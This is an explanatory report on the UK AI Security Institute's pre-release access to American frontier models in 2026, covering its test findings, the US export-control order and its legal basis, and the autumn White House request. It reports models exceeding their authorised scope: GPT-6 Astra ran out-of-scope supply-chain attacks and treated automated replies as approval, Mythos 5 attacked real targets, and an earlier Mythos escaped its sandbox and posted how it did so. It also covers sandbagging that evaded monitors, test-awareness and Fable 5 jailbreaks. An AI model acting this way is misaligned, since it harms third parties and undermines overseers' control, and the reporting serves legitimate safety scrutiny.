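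AISI did not need early access to learn this, because Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June. It did need the classifiers turned off, and it says the configurations it tested were not commercially available. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second outside tester disclosed similar incidents on the same day. Anthropic has described four of its own, which occurred when an evaluation partner mistakenly connected Claude to the internet, and said it would also study AISI's transcripts. AISI made the clearest changes, restricting internet access and starting to build live monitoring. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI later ran Zero Energy with the internet off.

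AISI also began to look for the same behaviour in simulations. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, it tested the model with the cyber classifiers off, in an environment with simulated people and a simulated internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (compromising software that other people rely on) against targets outside the scope of its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none.

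AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed such an attack. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated that reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

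OpenAI had reached a much more favourable conclusion in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document it published at the release on 3 September. The card describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both results could be right, since a model might behave better in ordinary programming work and worse when someone gives it a difficult hacking goal. But a customer who read only OpenAI's document would have expected Astra to be the safer model in both kinds of work.

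That customer had to wait 25 days, until AISI published its view on 28 September, so early access did not give the public an independent finding at launch. AISI's result is not known to have changed the release either. OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards before launch because it judged that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's own safety framework, and it attributes that judgement to its own investigation. AISI notes that the standard safeguards are designed to block the behaviour it found.

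### Repairs to safeguards

The best evidence that AISI's work changes products is still the repairs OpenAI and Anthropic made after the 2025 safeguard tests. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits the joint work with "real-world security improvements", and the company thereby admitted that products it was selling had flaws.

CAISI, the American institute, also found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. It had early access to the agent and tested the released version too. OpenAI would therefore still have government testers if it lost AISI, and testers can find serious flaws even after a launch.

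Safeguards had become harder to defeat by the end of 2025. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from AISI's parent department, DSIT, states that the time AISI's experts needed to find a general way round a model's safeguards rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. That is roughly a 40-fold increase, although every system AISI tested remained vulnerable. AISI deserves some of the credit, but the 40-fold figure does not separate its contribution from the developers' own work.

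Fixes do not always carry over to the next model. According to the blogger thezvi's post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which draws on OpenAI's safety document, the company adjusted how readily GPT-6.2 Astra refuses high-risk requests after noticing that its resistance to jailbreaks had slipped. An institute that loses access for one release may miss the return of a weakness it helped fix in the previous one. A testing window as short as the one for Claude Sonnet 4.5 may also leave enough time to find a flaw but not to check the fix.

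| Test | Was access before release necessary? | Did AISI need a non-public version? | Known effect on a release or safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Not to find flaws, but it allows repair before the public is exposed | It used non-public tools and details of the safeguards | OpenAI changed products, policies and classifiers |
| Mythos Preview, April and May 2026 | Yes, since the public could not use the model | Yes | None |
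| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | No | Yes, with cyber classifiers off | None; AISI changed its own security |
| GPT-6 Astra in simulations, September 2026 | Only for results by launch, and AISI published 25 days later | Yes, with cyber classifiers off | None |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, November 2026 | Only for a head start of a few days | Yes, with cyber safeguards off | None; the NCSC issued advice |

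AISI would lose less by getting versions without classifiers on launch day, instead of a week before release, than by getting the finished product early with every filter on. The exception is a model that the developer never releases, because AISI would have no later chance to test it.

### What early tests miss

An early test that finds a dangerous capability is much more informative than one that finds none, because a model that fails a task may have run out of time or be deliberately underperforming. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to underperform on a test, could do so without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra does this unprompted on a large scale, but an outside institute with a few days and less information would find it harder to tell.

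Models also increasingly recognise tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of doing so than its predecessor. AISI says the main limitation of its September result is that Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation. The model might have attacked more freely because it believed nobody would be hurt. AISI still thinks it possible that Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation, partly because of the real incidents in July.

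Some behaviour appears only during long use inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recounts incidents that Anthropic disclosed, in which earlier versions of Mythos acted recklessly or deceptively. One escaped a restricted environment and then described on public websites how it had done so. An institute that receives only a nearly finished version has little chance of seeing such behaviour.

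The test results are limited evidence that models could cause real harm. Zero Energy had no human defenders, cloud services or real users. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. In biology, models now far exceed PhD-level experts on AISI's questions, where the experts scored 38%, but AISI accepts that knowledge alone does not make a model as useful in a laboratory as a trained researcher. It therefore also tests how well models write protocols and solve practical problems.

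Better tests would do less to fix AISI's dependence on the companies. The developer chooses which version to send, when to send it and which filters to remove, so it could delay the next model for an institute that publishes an embarrassing result. In the one encouraging case on the public record, AISI published its unfavourable findings about GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, and six weeks later OpenAI still gave it GPT-6.2 Astra before release. One company's behaviour over six weeks is weak evidence, and outsiders cannot know whether AISI softened or dropped other findings to protect its access.

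The developer decides whether to release a model, even after a very bad test result. OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra on sale within days of the Zero Energy runs. The release may have been reasonable given the added safeguards, but AISI could not have made the company wait.

### The value of a finding without a veto

Defenders of AISI's approach can answer that a government can benefit from knowing about a release even if it does not stop it. The Zero Energy result is their best example. AISI shared it with the Prime Minister before publication, and the NCSC immediately used it to warn British organisations. The NCSC told them to treat any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date, to disconnect systems that did not need to be on the internet, and to fix flaws in exposed systems within hours. Haigh expects open-weight models to have the same ability during 2027. If he is right, British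 organisations have roughly a year to prepare before attackers can run such a model without any company's safeguards.

AISI could describe the network, the number of attempts, the cost and the mistakes in its own test, which gives readers some means of judging OpenAI's public claim that Astra was its first model at the Critical level. OpenAI's rating of its own product does not show a hospital or a bank how Astra performs against a network like theirs. It is still reasonable to object that Britain could have issued its warning without AISI, because OpenAI had already announced the rating and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Haigh's admission that none of the advice was new.

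Independent findings also make it harder for developers to control what the public believes about their models. AISI's figures limited what Anthropic could claim for Mythos and contradicted the impression OpenAI gave of Astra's restraint. Such findings have become scarcer since CAISI stopped publishing its own. This benefit depends on AISI being free to publish as well as to test, because a private warning can help a developer repair a model but does not inform customers.

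## Can the US government legally stop a company from sharing a model abroad?

The US government can probably stop a company from sending model weights abroad. It is much less clear whether the government can stop people abroad from sending prompts to a model that stays on American servers, which is how foreign institutes do most of their testing. No court seems to have settled the question. But when the Commerce Department tried to block this kind of access in June 2026, Anthropic complied within hours, and the British government could not regain access until the US government reversed its decision.

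### The June order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general customers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners.

AISI had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards in testing. Xander Davies, who worked on the tests, said in a 9 June post quoted by The Stack that he and a colleague had a working jailbreak within a few hours of getting access. After two more days, they could sometimes make the model carry out several harmful steps with software tools. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.

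A different jailbreak seems to have prompted the order. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The Stack could not tell whether AISI's jailbreak also contributed to the order, whose wording covered AISI.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious Amazon's finding was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its small and much older Haiku 4.5, and reported that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. These are the company's own results, but they are specific enough for others to check.

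On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report reprinted as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company failed to comply. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the order disproportionate but said it would obey. Because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, it shut both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

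Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, spent the weekend trying to get an exemption. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* repeats a Telegraph report in which a source close to President Trump gave Britain "zero chance". The report relied on one anonymous source, but the prediction proved correct. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that administration officials had also indicated they would rather lift the restriction for everyone than exempt a single ally. At that week's G7 summit in France, leaders and Lutnick discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced models. One source told The Nightly that the partners could be countries or companies.

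The first relaxation favoured American companies. In a second letter on 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, and to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts the number of organisations at around 100. All of them were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). British employees of a listed company could therefore use Mythos 5, but the British government could not. Fable 5 remained unavailable, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

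On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 came back more slowly. Anthropic no longer needed a licence, but said it was still coordinating with the government about giving Mythos 5 to more of its Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

### Did AISI lose the models too?

The public record doesn't establish whether AISI kept any access between 12 and 30 June. Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentions AISI's tests before the launch but not what happened to its access afterwards. Chatham House writes that American limits on foreign access apply to safety institutes outside the United States, but doesn't name AISI.

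AISI most likely lost access. The letter covered every "foreign person", which under the export rules includes organisations as well as individuals. Anthropic said it had disabled the models for all users, and AISI was not among the American organisations on the 26 June list. AISI may have had an unpublished exemption, but Britain was publicly failing to get one at the time.

The interruption was short. AISI was running Mythos 5 without its cyber classifiers by 25 July, when the first incident outside its tests occurred. The order may have contributed to the interim results that Charlie Maynard complained about, but the shortened testing period he blamed could equally have been the time before launch.

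### The legal basis of the letter

American export controls cover information as well as physical goods. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department its authority, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations. BIS usually publishes a list of controlled items, so exporters can check whether they need a licence.

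An is-informed letter is much faster. BIS privately tells one company that a particular export now needs a licence, and the requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally comes before a new rule. BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the Anthropic letter and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments have a formal say when a company applies for an ordinary export licence. Kessler indicated that assessing the models' risks was CAISI's job.

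Lutnick cited two legal provisions. The broader one, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. One can easily argue that a model with Mythos 5's hacking ability qualifies. But the next part of the same law requires an interagency process and public notice before the department identifies a technology for control. In a letter to Lutnick of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had met these requirements. Kessler's testimony suggests that the interagency process, at least, did not happen.

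The other provision, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Britain is not one of them, and neither are most of the countries whose citizens lost access. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give Commerce some factual grounds to worry about foreign intelligence services. But in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it finds no precedent for using this rule to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

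Commerce could answer that a ban limited to China would be easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account through a company in London. That concern is reasonable for a product with millions of anonymous users, but it is a poor reason to cut off a British government institute whose staff Anthropic already knows.

The letter applied to people inside the United States through the rule on **deemed exports**. When someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, the law treats this as an export to the foreign national's country. An American engineer who shows controlled source code to a British colleague in San Francisco has exported it to Britain under this rule. Lutnick also included deemed re-exports, in which someone abroad passes American technology to a national of a third country. This could affect AISI if it held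 a controlled model in London and let a French employee work on it.

These rules apply only if the model is something BIS can control and the company has exported or released it. Mayer Brown regards Commerce's claim as new on both points. The department had never treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and had long held that using software remotely is not an export.

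### A tester in London

Suppose a British tester in London asks an Anthropic model on a server in California to find a flaw in a piece of code. The server runs the model and sends back a few paragraphs of text, but the weights never leave the server. If Anthropic closes the tester's account, the tester still has the answer but can no longer use the model.

Under the approach BIS followed until June, giving someone abroad remote access to a model is not an export. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treat remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules when the provider transfers no technology or source code. Cloud companies have relied on these opinions for years, and they were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter.

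If Anthropic sends AISI the weights, AISI will have a complete copy of the model in London. It can run the model, retrain it and examine its internals, and the US government can't switch it off. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself.

Commerce would still need a rule that makes this export subject to a licence. The Biden administration put some model weights on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule within months. BIS could send another is-informed letter, but it would have to explain how a copy in London risks ending up with Chinese or Russian intelligence. It could say that spies might steal the copy, which is more convincing for a file on a British server than for a conversation. Alternatively, BIS could publish a new control.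 Mayer Brown suggests using BIS's temporary category for items not yet on its list, once the government has decided which technical features of a model concern it.

Flying to California to work in Anthropic's offices would not avoid the problem, because any release of technology to a British visitor there is a deemed export to Britain. If the tester only types prompts, the dispute is the same as before. Commerce has a much stronger case if Anthropic's engineers show the tester source code or let them work directly with the weights.

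Much of the access that evaluators want lies between these two examples. Log-probabilities may reveal something about a model's architecture, and documents on the design of its classifiers explain how a piece of security software works. BIS could more plausibly describe sharing either as a release of technology than it could sharing an ordinary answer. AISI therefore has the most legal protection when it does simple black-box testing, and the US government can more easily restrict the closer access that would make AISI's results more reliable.

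### Is using a model the same as receiving it?

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that a user who sends prompts has not received the technology. When BIS revised its rules in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release. The possibility of access is not a release either, because it reveals nothing about the underlying technology. A Fable user sees only answers, not the weights, architecture or source code. If the essay is right, Commerce had no authority to bar foreigners in the United States from using the models. The argument also helps the tester in London, because if only the answer left California, it is hard to say what Anthropic exported.

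According to the essay, Commerce will probably reply by pointing to **distillation**, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. The new model can acquire much of the original's ability even though its developer never sees the original's weights. On this view, someone with enough access to a model can in effect take it back to their own country. Anthropic is badly placed to dismiss this danger because it has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of extracting Claude's abilities this way.

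Harvard Law Review argues by analogy with ordinary software that the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chatbot's answers a controlled release. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and people can read, but expressly excludes object code, the translated version a computer runs. Object code is excluded even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source from it, slowly and with difficulty.

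This is a good argument, though the comparison is not exact. The exclusion for object code is part of the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States, so it helps someone in London less directly. A rival may also find it easier to distill a model than to reconstruct source code, since distilling mostly involves asking the model questions. But distillation takes a great many answers. The risk of it could justify limits on bulk use, or on users connected to a rival developer, much more easily than a ban on a single prompt from anyone who isn't American. AISI sends models thousands of automated prompts, but it does so to test them, and Anthropic can see what it is doing.

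Rozenshtein offers Commerce a way to avoid this argument. The export rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and they already control some software and equipment for cyberattacks. If a model writes instructions for building such a tool and sends them to a user abroad, the instructions themselves may be controlled technology. The company would clearly have released them, even if the model's weights stayed in California.

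Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick instead imposed the licence requirement on the models themselves, without naming any dangerous outputs or the controlled items they would help someone build. A ban on all use would also cover answers that do not exist yet, which looks like the "potential access" that BIS has said is not a release. Rozenshtein himself thinks the case for a blanket ban depends on whether Anthropic's filters work. If they reliably stop dangerous answers, it is hard to defend a ban that also covers harmless questions.

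Even so, his theory is bad for foreign institutes. AISI asks models for working cyberattacks, often with the classifiers switched off, so if dangerous outputs are exports, its testing is among the clearest examples. An ordinary customer who asks Fable 5 to tidy up a spreadsheet receives nothing that anyone would call controlled.

Anthropic might have had another defence for Fable 5, because the regulations exempt software that is already widely available and the company had released the model to the general public. The exemption would not cover Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, or any model that AISI receives before launch.

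In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown read the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover such access, since the House would otherwise have had little reason to pass it. The bill had not become law by the time of the June order. If it becomes law, most of the argument over whether a prompt is a release will no longer matter, but Commerce will still have to show that the model is a controlled item.

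Economic sanctions are a possible alternative to export controls. The US Treasury already forbids American companies to provide certain cloud services to Russia, so it has experience of restricting remote use. But it acts under a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which exempts "informational materials" from sanctions, and a model's answers arguably qualify. According to the Harvard Law Review, sanctions are an even weaker option than export controls.

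### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued the federal government in Washington on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also cited the protection for informational materials. According to The Next Web (2026), it asked the court to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction to block enforcement in the meantime.

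Commerce withdrew the order a week later, and by then Legion had Fable 5 back. The complaint is not known to have been ruled on or dismissed, and courts are generally reluctant to rule on an order no longer in force. The main legal questions therefore remain open, and BIS can make the same claims in its next letter.

Even a successful lawsuit could take too long to help an evaluator, as Anthropic's other dispute with the government suggests. In late February and early March 2026, Trump and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic sued. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered the government's full justification only about six months later, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which called the supporting record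 "slim". A court can grant a temporary injunction much sooner, but AISI has sometimes had less than a week with a model before its release, and few lawsuits produce a useful result that quickly.

AISI would also have less to sue over than Legion, which was a paying customer with a contract. No published agreement gives AISI a right to any Anthropic model, so even if a judge found the order unlawful, the ruling might only leave Anthropic free to share its models with AISI again.

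### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, Trump signed an executive order that appeared to promise a gentler approach, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary system that would let developers show new models to the government before anyone else outside the company.

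The system applies only to covered frontier models, those whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that the director of the National Security Agency sets after consulting other officials. The tests behind the threshold are classified, so a foreign institute may be unable to work out for itself whether a model is covered. A model could be very dangerous in biology and still fall outside the system.

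A developer that takes part can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". Press accounts often describe this as 30 days before public release. Because AISI normally gets a model between the company's own testing and the public launch, a period reserved for the government could shorten AISI's access. If a developer has a finished model 35 days before its planned launch, and the US government takes its full 30 days while every other outsider waits, AISI has five days left. The developer can give AISI more time only by delaying the launch or persuading the government to finish early.

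The order doesn't require foreign governments to wait, and it doesn't mention foreign institutes. Developers and the government may jointly choose the trusted partners, whose early access is meant to encourage secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Those goals fit a bank or a power company better than a foreign testing institute. If AISI counts as a trusted partner, the US government has a say in whether it receives the model and can get access first. If it doesn't, the order doesn't prevent a developer from giving AISI the model on the same day as CAISI. But the order doesn't protect AISI if American officials ask the developer to wait, as they did in September.

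Section 3 of the order ends with a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days later, Lutnick imposed a licence requirement on two new models. This was legally compatible with the clause, which limits only what section 3 authorises, because Lutnick relied on export law. Another part of the order preserves departments' existing legal powers and states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer or foreign institute could not have used the clause against him. When Lutnick announced that Fable 5 could return, he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. This came close to the preclearance that section 3 does not authorise,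 although the model had already been on sale.

In the July hearing, the Democratic congressman Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary system. Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau BIS, replied that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. Participation is still voluntary on paper, but his answer suggests that BIS might limit where a company can share its models if it declines.

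### Why a doubtful order can still work

A company that receives an is-informed letter has to decide what to do before any judge has reviewed it. The company may face criminal penalties if it ignores a lawful order, whereas obeying an unlawful one loses it some business for a while. Anthropic had more at risk in June 2026 because it had filed confidentially a few weeks earlier to sell shares to the public, at a valuation of more than $900 billion, and was already fighting the Pentagon. Commerce's legal case therefore only had to be strong enough that Anthropic would not risk ignoring the letter.

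Negotiation was also quicker than litigation. Anthropic's staff met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June, and the company had its models back about two weeks later. In return, it trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report, although this meant refusing more harmless requests. It also promised the US government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and computing power for the government's tests. According to the law firm Steptoe, Fable 5 returned on condition that Anthropic look for its own security flaws, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. Anthropic presents its promises partly as a continuation of earlier work. Its announcement includes no similar promise to a foreign institute.

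More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, from companies including Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter against the order, and Rozenshtein thought a long ban could have damaged confidence in the whole American AI industry. This pressure is probably part of why Commerce gave way so quickly, and it is the best reason to expect such orders to be rare and short.

But much of that pressure existed because Americans had also lost access to the models. Anthropic could easily cut off AISI alone, because it knows the institute's testers and arranges their access separately. If a letter covered only foreign government evaluators, every American customer would keep access, and companies like Legion would have no reason to sue. The legal objections would be just as strong, but hardly anyone in the United States would have a reason to raise them.

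## How did Britain lose and regain access in autumn 2026?

The restriction that Washington placed on AISI in September came close to this. It did not affect American customers, and it was a request that no developer had a known legal duty to follow. According to press reports, it came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House office for cybersecurity policy. Nobody has published its text, so there is much less evidence about it than about the June order.

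In the table below, "confirmed" means an organisation involved has publicly described the event. "Officially stated" means a minister has described it on the record, but outsiders cannot check the minister's account.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only | Confirmed |
| Before 3 September | AISI tests GPT-6 Astra before its release | Confirmed |
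| By 9 September | News breaks that AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 | Unnamed British officials, then confirmed by AISI's director |
| By 24 September | ONCD asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI | Unnamed American and British officials |
| By 11 October | The White House drops the request | A newspaper report, which a minister's speech largely supports |
| 12 October | AISI is testing Gemini 4 Argon | Officially stated |
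| By 9 November | AISI tests the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release | Press coverage of the launch |
| 10–13 November | AISI tests GPT-6.2 Astra before its release | Confirmed |

### The missing model

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) announced another pair of models built like Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5.1 went on general sale, while Mythos 5.1, whose safeguards allow more cybersecurity and biology work, went only to approved partners. Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was available to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to add more partners, including some abroad, "as quickly as possible".

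The Financial Times then reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before the launch, although comparable American organisations had. British officials told the newspaper they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American AI companies. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. Anthropic did not explain its decision publicly or, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, to AISI.

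AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a September letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. Byrne had already complained, in a letter of 7 September titled *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), that AISI had left a July meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months and had then offered a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences.

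De Zoete presented Britain's lack of access to the model as part of a general restriction. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the launch that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). He said that AISI was in daily contact with Anthropic and pointed out that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. Mint quotes him as saying that AISI could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". In July, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had given the same committee a noticeably stronger assurance, that AISI had evaluated all the core frontier models of recent generations.

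AISI could presumably still test Fable 5.1 as a customer, but it didn't have the version with looser safeguards. It had a particular reason to want that version after Mythos 5, the previous model in the series, attacked real people during its tests in July.

Anthropic has since published its own comparison of the Mythos models, summarised in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The company tested them in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running software, using more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could complete only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. AISI had no chance to check Mythos 5.1's behaviour for itself before American organisations began using it.

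### The White House request

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister, met Trump in New York the same day. Burnham was there for the United Nations General Assembly, where he proposed that AISI take a leading role in international AI safety.

Two days later Politico reported that ONCD had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior administration official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The official added that "they're American companies" and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

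A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. That official and Politico's source both spoke anonymously, but they worked for different governments and described the same request, so the request very probably existed. On the record, the British government neither confirmed nor denied it. The government said, in a statement quoted by Business Standard, that AISI "continues to work closely with the US government" and with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies declined to comment.

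Press accounts differ on what would have ended the wait. Politico reported that the US government had to test the models first. Bloomberg later wrote that American authorities had to deem them secure and that the policy required White House approval. These differences matter to a foreign institute because testing might take a few weeks, securing American systems might take months, and officials can refuse approval altogether. No public document settles the question. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that the administration had declined to publish its AI security framework, and that prominent groups on both the left and the right had written to ask for it.

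### The October reversal

On Sunday 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position. American developers could again give AISI early access "without running afoul of" the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). A longer version of the same Reuters story, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), adds that spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. The Telegraph credited lobbying by Narayan, who himself credited a recent summit with King Charles III that had brought ministers and technology executives together.

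In a speech in London the next day, Narayan said that Britain had been working with the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before their release. By saying "retain", he avoided admitting that AISI had lost any access, and The Indian Express points out that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss. Narayan also announced that AISI was now evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

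This was the first on-the-record evidence that AISI had a new American model after the September reports. It is weak evidence that the White House had reversed its request, because Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of that request. Google had also announced Argon on 30 September, so AISI may have started after the first outside users did.

When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last, he replied that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", though he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. The minister did not mention a signed commitment, and he probably would have if one existed. Neither government has published one since, and the White House is not known to have announced the reversal. ONCD could therefore make the same request again without breaking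 any public promise.

### What AISI has tested since

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. According to Help Net Security, AISI tested the model underlying both before release, as did the outside evaluators METR and Frontier Design. This is the best evidence that the reversal had a practical effect, because Anthropic had withheld the previous Mythos model. On 10 November, AISI began testing a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Within about a month of Narayan's speech, both companies that Politico named had given AISI early access to a new model.

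AISI has published much more about OpenAI's new models than about Anthropic's. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for three OpenAI models on its hardest simulated network, and AISI expects to test models from other developers "in the future". More than three weeks after the launch of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic calls its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering, AISI had evidently not tested it on that network. Limited access may not be the reason, since the network was new and a single run can take more than a day. But it isn't publicly known how long AISI had the model, or whether it received a version without cyber safeguards, so it is too early to say that Anthropic has restored the access it gave in the spring.

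There is no public evidence that Anthropic ever shared Mythos 5.1 with the AI Security Institute (AISI). As of 26 October, AISI's website listed a September evaluation of GPT-6 Astra and an October study of Mythos 5's July attacks, but no evaluation of Mythos 5.1. AISI doesn't publish everything it does, so it could have tested the model privately. By 9 November the question had lost most of its practical importance, because Anthropic had replaced Mythos 5.1 after 69 days and Britain would have learned little about the newest model from a test of the old one.

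It is also unclear whether AISI tested the three models launched on 22 September before their release. ITPro reported that it had not, calling this a second blow to the institute within a month, but neither company confirmed the report. The Next Web had suggested in September that Anthropic's next frontier model would show whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception, and Mythos 5.2 suggests that it was. But if Anthropic also withheld Opus 5.5, released between the two, the restriction covered at least two models and ended only when Washington relented.

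### Why did AISI get GPT-6 Astra?

The American official's claim about "every new frontier model" is hard to reconcile with the fact that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, despite the model's Critical cyber rating. AISI had also received Mythos and Fable models early.

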